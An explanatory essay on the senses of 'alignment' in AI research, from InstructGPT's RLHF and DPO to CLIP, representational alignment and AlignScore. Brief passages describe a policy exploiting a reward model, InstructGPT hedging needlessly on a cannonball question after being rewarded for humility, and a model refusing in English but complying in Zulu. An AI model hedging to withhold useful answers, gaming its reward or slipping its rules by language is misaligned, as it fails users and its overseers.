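InstructGPT's training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and others had developed it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers had since used it to train models to summarise text. Ouyang and colleagues applied it in three steps to a much wider range of requests.

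OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The prompts came from customers and from the contractors themselves. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the answers.

The second step is to collect comparisons, because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward.

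A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two rewards into a predicted preference. If the answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(*r*₁) ÷ [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)]

where exp(*r*) is the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *r*. For rewards of 2 and 1, this gives

7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

so the reward model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the first answer. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's actual choice. If the contractor chose the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the contractor chose the second, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. Only the difference between them matters. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

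In the third step, the model from the first step answers about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model takes the place of the contractors. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The danger is that the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the ones it learned from. A language model that pursues the reward too far may find strange answers that the reward model rates highly and people would not. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each answer, training tries to maximise

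reward − *β* × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability)

where *β* sets the price of drifting.

Suppose that only two answers are possible, with rewards of 2 and 1, that the starting model gives each of them half the time, and that *β* is 1. Averaged over the answers the model gives, the results are:

| How often the model gives the better answer | Average reward | Average penalty | Total |
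|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The total is highest at 73%, so the trained model still gives the worse answer about a quarter of the time. If *β* were 0.5, the penalty for drifting would be smaller and the total would be highest at 88%.

### What InstructGPT achieved, and the alignment tax

The results were striking for early 2022. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with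 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction. It was also no less biased than GPT-3.

Training also lowered the model's scores on tests of reading comprehension, choosing a sensible ending for a passage, and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". They worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use models that were more capable but less aligned. They reduced the losses on every test by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. This eliminated the loss on passage endings, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

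Askell and colleagues had looked for the same alignment tax and found that it depended on model size. When the prompt began with their sample conversations, small models got worse at writing Python code, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better. A follow-up from Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports that large models did better after RLHF on almost all tests of capability. These results could mean that alignment doesn't reduce capability and may even increase it, or that the training had improved something other than alignment.

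Ouyang and colleagues were unusually frank about whose preferences they had aligned the model to. They wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of their contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, rather than to "human values". The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They followed instructions written by the researchers and worked on prompts from customers, most of whom had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. During training the contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers "really care about".

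### From a quality to a stage of training

RLHF took a lot of computation and was often unstable, since it meant training several large models and generating new answers throughout. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the need for both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the known result that the model that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r* ÷ *β*) and rescales the results to add up to one.

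This means that one can also work backwards, from the probabilities to the rewards. In the example above, training raised the better answer from 50% to 73% and lowered the other from 50% to 27%. With *β* equal to 1, the difference in reward must have been

ln(0.73 ÷ 0.50) − ln(0.27 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 1

which is the original gap between 2 and 1. The rescaling affects both answers equally, so it cancels out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implied difference into the reward model's loss and adjusts the language model itself to make the loss small. The language model thus learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text, and at least as good at summaries and short dialogues.

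Rafailov and colleagues wrote of aligning models "with human preferences", so the target was still explicit. But they called the corresponding part of training the "preference learning stage". *LIMA* (2023), published the same month, used "alignment" itself as the name of a stage. Its "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If alignment only gives the model a manner of speaking, a small number of examples should be enough, and the *LIMA* team collected only 1,000 prompts and responses. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant and were "stylistically aligned with each other". Within two paragraphs, the paper uses the word for both a stage of training and a similarity between texts.

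The hypothesis matters to the dispute over capability because, if true, it implies that this stage adds almost no ability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that the early studies showed that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis lacks a precise definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities". Its supporters have offered three different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, that changing a few of its parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. A model could meet one of these standards and fail another.

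Textbooks have since adopted the name. Xiao and Zhu's book, first released in January 2025, devotes a chapter to "Alignment" and divides it into "instruction alignment" and "human preference alignment". The first covers fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and the second covers RLHF and DPO. The chapter also has a section on "inference-time alignment", which takes place while the model is in use rather than during training.

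Instruction fine-tuning was not always called alignment. In 2021 two groups built FLAN and T0, large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, and trained models on them. The titles of their papers use the terms "zero-shot learners" and "task generalization", meaning success on tasks the model has seen no examples of. OpenAI treated this work as both related research and competition. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each collection, using about a million examples, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time over the FLAN version's and 79% of the time over the T0 version's. Today a textbook can put both lines of work under "alignment".

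Jiang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, presents five projects as contributions to alignment. Two generate instructions for training, a third teaches models to take in updated facts, a fourth refines DPO in a way that improves question answering and mathematical reasoning, and a fifth tests whether models obey several constraints at once. Jiang describes the common goal as aligning models with "human expectations". Since people expect correct arithmetic too, almost any improvement to a language model counts as alignment by that standard.

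### Usage in 2026

"Aligned" can now mean only that a model has been through a certain procedure. Shapira and colleagues used it that way for every post-trained model they tested. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) use it even more narrowly in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They compare PPO, DPO and four related methods, and call them all "alignment algorithms". They started mostly with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, but they call these the "base" models and reserve "aligned" for the versions they trained further.

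In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model with a method called ORPO and scored its answers on a general test of conversation, reasoning and writing. Its average score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and it got worse in all eight categories. In the researchers' terminology the model is aligned because it went through the training procedure, but it is clearly less aligned than before if alignment means being helpful.

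Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not fit neatly under the name "alignment". The reward comes from a check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on a program, so nobody has to say which answer they prefer. Sinha and colleagues call it "post-training", and Xiao and Zhu discuss training for reasoning two chapters after alignment. Yet Jiang counts better mathematical reasoning as alignment when it comes from a version of DPO, and GRPO, one of the six "alignment algorithms" that Sinha and colleagues compare, began as a method for improving mathematical reasoning. In these works the label depends more on the method than on what the model learns to do. Asking what the model is being aligned to would distinguish training on preferences, where the target is people's judgments, from training on checkable answers, where it is an answer key.

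### Alignment or capability?

A forum commenter who disagreed with Christiano saw better instruction following as a gain in capability. Christiano counts training a model to follow an instruction as alignment if the model already understood it.

Examples in the InstructGPT paper suggest that GPT-3 could already do some tasks that it didn't do when simply asked. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it responded with three more requests for stories. InstructGPT wrote about the frog. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, although on other attempts it answered the question about half the time. They report that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting.

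The contractors' ratings are further evidence of this. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when the researchers put a few worked examples in front of GPT-3's prompt. The examples did not change GPT-3 itself, so some of its apparent weakness was a failure to use abilities it already had. The comparison does not show whether the remaining gap has the same cause or reflects a real difference in ability.

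It is less clear that GPT-3 "understood" the request for a story. On a web page, one writing exercise may come before another, so a list of further exercises is a reasonable continuation. GPT-3 may have captured the meaning of every word without having any reason to treat the text as a request addressed to it. Christiano's distinction does not settle whether learning to treat it as one improves understanding or compliance. The Codex test at least provides a criterion, which is whether the model can tell the two situations apart, but Chen and colleagues assumed this condition was met without testing it.

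OpenAI had a more general argument for the compliance view. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, which limited how much it could teach the model. The company said the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. This argument is plausible for InstructGPT, but it weakens as developers do more post-training, and even a small amount of data can teach a model something new.

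The Codex test has a related weakness. It counts a model as capable of a task if a relatively small amount of further training can bring the ability out. By that definition, the model could already do almost everything that brief post-training gets it to do, so almost every success of that training counts as a success in alignment. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring that the training draw on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". But they give no way to check which of the two the training has done, and that is the point in dispute.

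Some of InstructGPT's failures were failures of capability. It got worse when an instruction combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. A model that attempts this and names the wrong films may not know enough. Another failure looks more like misalignment. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility and the reward model had picked this up. If InstructGPT could have said plainly that the pumpkin would be destroyed, the training meant to align it had taught it to withhold a useful answer.

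Ouyang and colleagues also defended the name by pointing to the work's purpose. Companies often fine-tune models on human data, they noted, but usually to make a product good at one particular job, whereas OpenAI wanted methods for aligning general-purpose systems. They admitted that they were not facing the problems unique to superhuman AI, but they expected to learn more from systems that people used, and several proposals for aligning superhuman systems relied on RLHF. These are reasons to regard the project as alignment research, but they do not show that the resulting model is aligned. In a follow-up paper, Anthropic researchers expressed concern that such techniques might align models only "on the surface".

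The commenter's position also has some merit. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. A company would have had good commercial reasons to do this work even if nobody had worried about controlling advanced AI. That does not make it capability research in Christiano's sense, since training a model to use abilities it already has can be alignment even when it is profitable. But a company's spending on "alignment" may be a poor measure of how much it cares about the dangers that gave the field its name.

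Following instructions can also conflict with other things people want from an aligned system. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Judged only by the user's wishes, it was the better aligned of the two, because it followed the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues thought this readiness to follow harmful instructions was perhaps the model's greatest limitation, and they planned to use the same techniques to train later models to refuse. Developers have since used "alignment" both for training a model to do what its user asks and for training it to refuse.

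## What is aligned when images, languages or internal representations are "aligned"?

A chatbot that answers questions about photographs has usually gone through alignment twice. Its developers first match what a vision network computes from a picture to what a language model computes from words. They then train the combined system on examples and often on preferences, much as OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Only the second step concerns what people want. The first step is closer to what Brown and colleagues did when they linked French words to English ones.

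To match a picture with a word, the program first turns each into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from its input. The numbers work like coordinates. Training moves the points around until inputs that belong together lie in similar directions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To find it, one multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of both lists. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives

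(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

### Matching pictures to captions

OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN, both from 2021, applied this idea to pictures and captions. OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. Google used more than a billion pairs for ALIGN and did less to clean them. Each system has one network that embeds images and another that embeds text.

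The training method is called contrastive because it compares right matches with wrong ones. The program takes a batch of *N* pairs and computes the similarity *s*(*i*, *j*) of every image *i* to every caption *j*. The loss for image *i* is

−ln { exp[*s*(*i*, *i*) ÷ *τ*] ÷ ( exp[*s*(*i*, 1) ÷ *τ*] + … + exp[*s*(*i*, *N*) ÷ *τ*] ) }

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability the program gives the image's own caption. The temperature, *τ*, sets how sharply the program separates similar scores. The program computes the same loss for each caption, with the images as the candidates, and averages all the losses.

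Suppose a batch has two pairs, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other one. At a temperature of 0.1, the right caption gets a probability of

exp(8) ÷ [exp(8) + exp(2)] = 0.998

If the wrong caption's similarity were 0.6, the probability would fall to 0.88.

| Temperature | Similarity to the wrong caption | Probability of the right caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
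| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

At the low temperature, the easy case has almost no effect on training, which concentrates on the caption that is nearly right. At a temperature of 1, the two cases have similar effects.

With two candidates, this is the same formula that InstructGPT's reward model used to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, with similarity divided by temperature in place of the reward. A contractor chose the right answer for InstructGPT, whereas the right answer for CLIP is whichever text somebody had put next to the picture. Training adjusts both of CLIP's networks until their outputs match, so neither is the standard for the other.

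The matching also lets CLIP recognise objects without any further training on labelled photographs. To recognise a dog, it can compare a photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". OpenAI found that CLIP used this way was much more robust than conventional classifiers with the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

### Connecting a vision network to a language model

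CLIP can match a picture to a caption but can't hold a conversation about the picture. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, connected CLIP's vision network to a language model. The two networks produce lists of numbers that differ in length and have unrelated meanings, so LLaVA has a small network between them, called a projection, that converts image embeddings into the form the language model uses for words.

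"Visual Instruction Tuning", the paper that introduced LLaVA, calls the first stage of training "feature alignment". This stage keeps the image encoder and the language model frozen and adjusts only the projection between them, so that the language model produces the right caption when given the converted picture. The second stage also trains the language model, using conversations about images. Xiao and Zhu's textbook would call this second stage "instruction alignment", so LLaVA's training included both kinds of alignment.

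*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which a single linear projection from a vision network to a language model was enough for the language model to caption images and answer questions about them. This suggests that vision networks and language models organise their inputs in somewhat similar ways before anyone connects them.

### Does the picture match the prompt?

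Developers of image generators use "alignment" for how well a picture fits the prompt that produced it. The simplest score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and of the prompt. It is quick to compute but often doesn't reflect how the words in the prompt relate. For "a red cube on a blue sphere", a picture of a blue cube on a red sphere may score almost as well as a correct picture.

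Other methods break the prompt into questions and have a vision model answer them. Is there a cube? Is there a sphere? Is the cube red? Is the sphere blue? Is the cube on the sphere? The picture with the colours swapped scores three out of five, so the error is visible as long as the vision model can answer the questions.

In text-to-image generation, the picture is aligned to the prompt, so this use of "alignment" is close to instruction following. It corresponds to the first of Gabriel's six targets, the user's literal instructions. A fake photograph of a politician under arrest could get a perfect alignment score if the prompt asked for exactly that. Jha and colleagues class aligning a vision model to describe images accurately as "task reliability", the ideal under which an AI is aligned if it does what its developers intend.

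### Comparing two systems from the inside

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists also compare systems that nobody has trained to match. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The systems can be brains as well as networks. (The first half of the title uses "aligned" as office workers do, to mean "in agreement".)

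In one study, researchers showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and people. They recorded the monkeys' brain activity with electrodes and the people's with a scanner. Electrode readings and scans are not directly comparable, so the researchers made a table for each species of how differently the brain responded to every pair of pictures. They then correlated the two tables and found that the monkeys and people represented the objects in similar ways.

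Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure for neural networks, follows the same plan. Suppose that two networks each embed six words as a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | bus | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Network B | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The first step is to subtract each network's average, which is 5.5 for both. The next is to build a table for each network that holds the product of the numbers for every pair of words. (With longer embeddings, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds them up.) If *K* is network A's table and *L* is network B's, then

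CKA = (sum of *K* × *L* over all pairs) ÷ √[(sum of *K*²) × (sum of *L*²)]

The result is 1,122 ÷ 4,290 = 0.26, where 1 would mean that the two tables are the same apart from scale.

Another measure compares only which items are closest to each other. In both networks, "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbours, as are "car" and "bus", and "apple" and "pear". All six nearest neighbours agree, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1. The two networks are therefore perfectly aligned by this measure but poorly aligned by one that compares the whole arrangement. Much of the recent research on representational alignment depends on which kind of measure is chosen.

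### Do all models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, the images and text that networks learn from are different shadows of the same world.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a broad set of tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did. It then compared vision networks with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it placed close together belonged to images that a vision network also placed close together.

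Their mathematical argument concerns contrastive learners. Under ideal conditions, such a network makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

ln [how often they occur together ÷ how often they would by chance]

If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, any two pictures would occur together as often as the matching sentences. A network trained on the pictures and a network trained on the sentences would then learn the same similarities between events. Huh and colleagues checked this with colours. They arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and again by how often their names occur together in text. The two arrangements were roughly the same and resembled how people perceive colours.

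Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. No picture captures "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no sentence captures everything about a solar eclipse. They also left open how to interpret their highest score for language and vision, 0.16 out of a possible 1. The measure used each item's ten nearest neighbours, and on average fewer than two of the ten matched. Chance would give about 0.1 matches per item, so the resemblance is real but far from complete.

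#### Correcting for chance

The trend also depended on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had seen only a very weak trend with CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that network size alone can inflate such scores. When embeddings contain many more numbers than there are items to compare, CKA scores indicate similarity even between unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by luck.

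To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer went with their captions, repeated the entire comparison many times, and took the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time as the new zero. If the real score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is

(0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.14

After the correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Plato's student. Because a correlation of 0.45 remains, the correction weakens the case for convergence of the whole arrangement without ruling it out.

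*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counts how many links two models share. In the example with six words, each network needs five links. The two models share three (cat–dog, car–bus and apple–pear) but join these pairs to each other differently, so the score is 3/5.

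By this measure, too, language and vision models became more similar as they grew, even after the correction for chance. A study by You and colleagues found the same pattern with video and text. The trend flattened when they also required the distances to agree, but their standard was strict. In their "moderate" setting, a 1% difference in a distance cuts the credit for a shared link to about 37%, so two networks could have very similar distances and still fail.

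#### Adding more pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious problem in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. The nearest neighbour of a car in such a small collection may be the only other car, so two networks can pick the same neighbour because neither has a better option. With millions of pairs, the nearest image might show a car in the same pose while the nearest caption names the same model of car, so the networks would pick different neighbours.

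Koepke and colleagues kept their 1,024 queries but enlarged the collection they searched for neighbours. A vision network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in the original collection of 1,024 pairs, but 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still shared 35% to 62% in the enlarged collections, so the measure could still detect agreement. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable only when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

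The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues reported in the Aristotelian result may be agreement on broad categories, such as cars or birds, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection.

More detailed captions helped at first, as Huh and colleagues had predicted, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The trend across models also weakened. Newer language models did not become more similar to vision networks as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though some of the trend remained for tests of text prediction and common sense. Koepke and colleagues improved only the language models in this test. They tried vision networks of four sizes, but did not test what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

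There is other evidence for a shared structure. In 2025 researchers matched images with words without using any known pairs, though Koepke and colleagues note that this worked on small sets of simple categories. Together, the studies support the modest claim that networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from text divide the world into similar broad categories. The evidence that they are converging on the same detailed representation is weak.

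Philosophers have questioned whether the Platonic version makes sense. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that embeddings share structure across modalities, but argues that reality "is not a representation", so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If something in a network responds to horses, and also to cows on a dark night, what makes it a representation of horses and not of "horses or cows in the dark"? Similarity measures rest on correlations, which can't settle this, so two networks may score high without representing the same thing. The paper recommends studying how a network uses its representations in tasks.

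### Aligning languages

Cross-lingual alignment works much the same way. A program can embed English and French words separately, then look for a rotation that brings "cat" close to "chat". Huh and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained to encode text in one language worked with a network trained to decode text in another, because both arranged their inputs similarly.

The phrase "alignment across languages" comes directly from translation research. As in the word alignment of 1993, the target is the corresponding expression in another language. People who work on chatbot safety may use the phrase differently. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply when the user asks in Zulu, and developers who fix this by aligning the model's conduct to a rule may also say that they are aligning it across languages.

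### Did these uses come from MIRI?

Nearly all the uses so far answer the two questions in terms of matching.

| Use | What is aligned | To what | Where the sense comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | Embeddings of images and captions | Each other | Matching |
| Feature alignment | Converted image embeddings | The form a language model expects for words | Matching |
| Image–prompt scores | A generated picture | The words of the prompt | Matching, with an overlap with instruction following |
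| Representational alignment | How one system arranges its inputs | How another system arranges them | Matching |
| Cross-lingual embeddings | Words or sentences in one language | Their counterparts in another | Matching |

The forum history in *resolved who else prefers ai alignment to ai safety* traces nearly every current use of "AI alignment" at least partly to MIRI. The claim would be false for the word "alignment" on its own. Researchers were measuring "kernel alignment", the ancestor of CKA, in 2001. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a method that Goldstone and Rogosky published in 2002 for finding alignments between two systems of concepts. In December 2014, Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li released "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", a paper on linking parts of a picture to parts of a sentence. MIRI announced its agenda on "aligned" AI the same month,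 so Karpathy and Li can hardly have taken the word from it.

The word also came from the study of conversation. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) draws on a cognitive science theory that people understand each other by aligning how they process language as they talk. MIRI's success may have made the word more fashionable in all these fields, but they did not get it from MIRI.

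The claim holds up better for the full phrase "AI alignment". Jha and colleagues trace the phrase to research from around 2016 on keeping very capable AI under control, and say that other academics and companies picked it up later. It had reached the study of representations by 2023, when *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* called representational alignment, an older technical term, "a specific aspect of AI alignment".

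### Where the two senses meet

The training of LLaVA-RLHF, a 2023 version of LLaVA, involved both senses of alignment. Models like LLaVA sometimes describe things that are not in the picture. The developers attributed this to a "misalignment" between images and text, which is the matching sense, but they treated it with RLHF. People compared two answers about the same picture and marked the one that invented more, and a reward model learned from about 10,000 such comparisons. Because a model could still get high rewards for answers that only sounded right, the developers also gave the reward model reliable facts about each picture, such as captions written by people.

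The model's answers had two targets that can conflict, the picture and people's judgments of how well an answer fits it. If a photograph shows a kettle on a stove, a hurried judge may prefer an answer that invents a cat asleep on the floor, because it sounds more observant. Training on that judgment would make the model's answers fit the judge's preferences better but describe the picture less accurately. The extra facts were a way to keep the answers in line with both.

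Others have since used preference training without asking people for preferences. CycleReward, a 2025 project whose dataset Koepke and colleagues used, starts with an image and several computer-generated captions. An image generator turns each caption back into an image, and the caption whose image looks most like the original counts as preferred. The paper's title describes this as "image-text alignment without human preferences". The method comes from value alignment, through RLHF, but the target is again a match between image and text.

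In 2023 researchers adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) to image generators, using pairs of pictures from which people had chosen the one they liked better for a given prompt. People may choose a picture because it fits the prompt or because it is beautiful, so a generator can become more aligned with its users' preferences without following their prompts any more closely.

### Would similar representations make an AI safer?

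If representational alignment is an aspect of AI alignment, one might hope that a system that represents the world as people do will also share their values. Rane and colleagues argue that a system must share people's concepts before it can share their values. A young child who thinks that a tall glass holds more juice than a short, wide one can't easily agree with an adult on a fair division. Similarly, a classifier that calls something a wolf because there is snow in the background has not learned what people mean by "wolf". An AI with an equally mistaken concept of harm could try to avoid harm and still cause it.

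This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it shows at most that shared concepts are necessary for alignment. A con artist has to understand honesty, trust and fear much as the victim does. In Christiano's terms, better concepts help an AI know what its operator wants but do not make the AI try to do it.

The experiments that Muttenthaler and colleagues review mostly concern ability. Vision networks adjusted to match people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out became better at learning from a few examples and at spotting anomalies. But more similarity does not always help. In the 2023 study of few-shot learning, networks very similar to people and networks very unlike them both learned from fewer examples than those in between.

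Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behaviour. Two sorting programs can use different methods and return the same list, and two networks can process an input alike at first and then diverge. They see some promise for aligning values in "representation engineering", in which researchers find a direction in a model's embeddings associated with honesty and push the model along it. This changes the model's behaviour without requiring its representation of honesty to resemble a person's.

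Comparing representations may have a more practical use in detecting damage to a model. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, argue that tests of a language model's answers do not show how it relates concepts to one another, so they also examine its embeddings. They retrained a small Llama model to treat a set of different words as having the same definition. Their comparison of the model's embeddings tracked the damage as the retraining became more aggressive. A developer could use such a test to detect tampering with a model's concepts, although a model with intact concepts could still have bad aims.

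## How did factual accuracy come under the name?

Researchers came to call factual accuracy "alignment" in two ways. Some built programs that measure how well one text supports another, and used "alignment" to mean that the texts match. Others trained chatbots to make fewer false statements and considered this part of aligning them. Both groups speak of "factuality", although an answer can be supported by a text and still be false.

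Suppose a user gives a chatbot a travel brochure and asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1932, but the brochure misprints the year as 1923. If the chatbot answers "1923", its answer is supported by the brochure but false. Whether the chatbot is being honest depends on what the model internally represents as true. It is honest if it learned in training that the year was 1923, but not if it learned the right year and still states 1923 as a fact. In the second case, it could honestly say that the brochure gives the year as 1923.

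| Answer | What the model represents as true | True? | Supported by the brochure? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1923" | 1923 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "1923" | 1932 | No | Yes | No |
| "1932" | 1932 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "1932" | Nothing: it is guessing | Yes | No | No |

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar line between truth and honesty. It calls a model truthful if its answers match "world knowledge", the facts that people generally accept, and honest if they match "model knowledge", what the model has learned. It also divides hallucinations, the usual name for false statements by a language model, into two kinds. A hallucination is "faithful" if the model is repeating a falsehood it learned, and "unfaithful" if the model is making something up or contradicting what it learned. Training a model to be honest can't remove faithful hallucinations, because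 the model is already saying what it learned.

### Measuring whether one text supports another

AlignScore, a program from 2023, measures how well one text supports another. In a follow-up paper, *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, its developers Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) call one text aligned with another if the second supports all the information in the first. In their example, "I have been in the US" is aligned with "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby," while "I have been in Europe" contradicts it and "Kentucky has the best fried chicken" doesn't follow from it. The relation runs in only one direction, since someone who has been in the US may never have been in Kentucky. Zha and colleagues cite the word alignment of Brown and colleagues as an earlier example of the approach, so this use of "alignment" comes from translation research, not AI safety.

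*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how AlignScore works. Its developers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 4.7 million pairs of texts, each made up of a context and a claim. The pairs came from seven kinds of task, including question answering, summarisation and paraphrase. Some pairs are labelled "aligned" or "not aligned", some have labels that include a third option for claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts, and others have a score between 0 and 1. Many question-answering datasets contain only right answers, so the developers produced wrong ones by hiding the right answer in the passage and having another model guess it. Some of the guesses were right, which put false labels in the training data.

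To score a summary, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the summary into sentences. It estimates the probability that each sentence is aligned with each chunk, keeps the highest figure for each sentence, and averages these. Suppose a source has three chunks and a summary has two sentences. If the first sentence gets 0.02, 0.96 and 0.10, and the second gets 0.05, 0.03 and 0.30, the score is

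(0.96 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.63

The low figure for the second sentence suggests that the summariser invented it.

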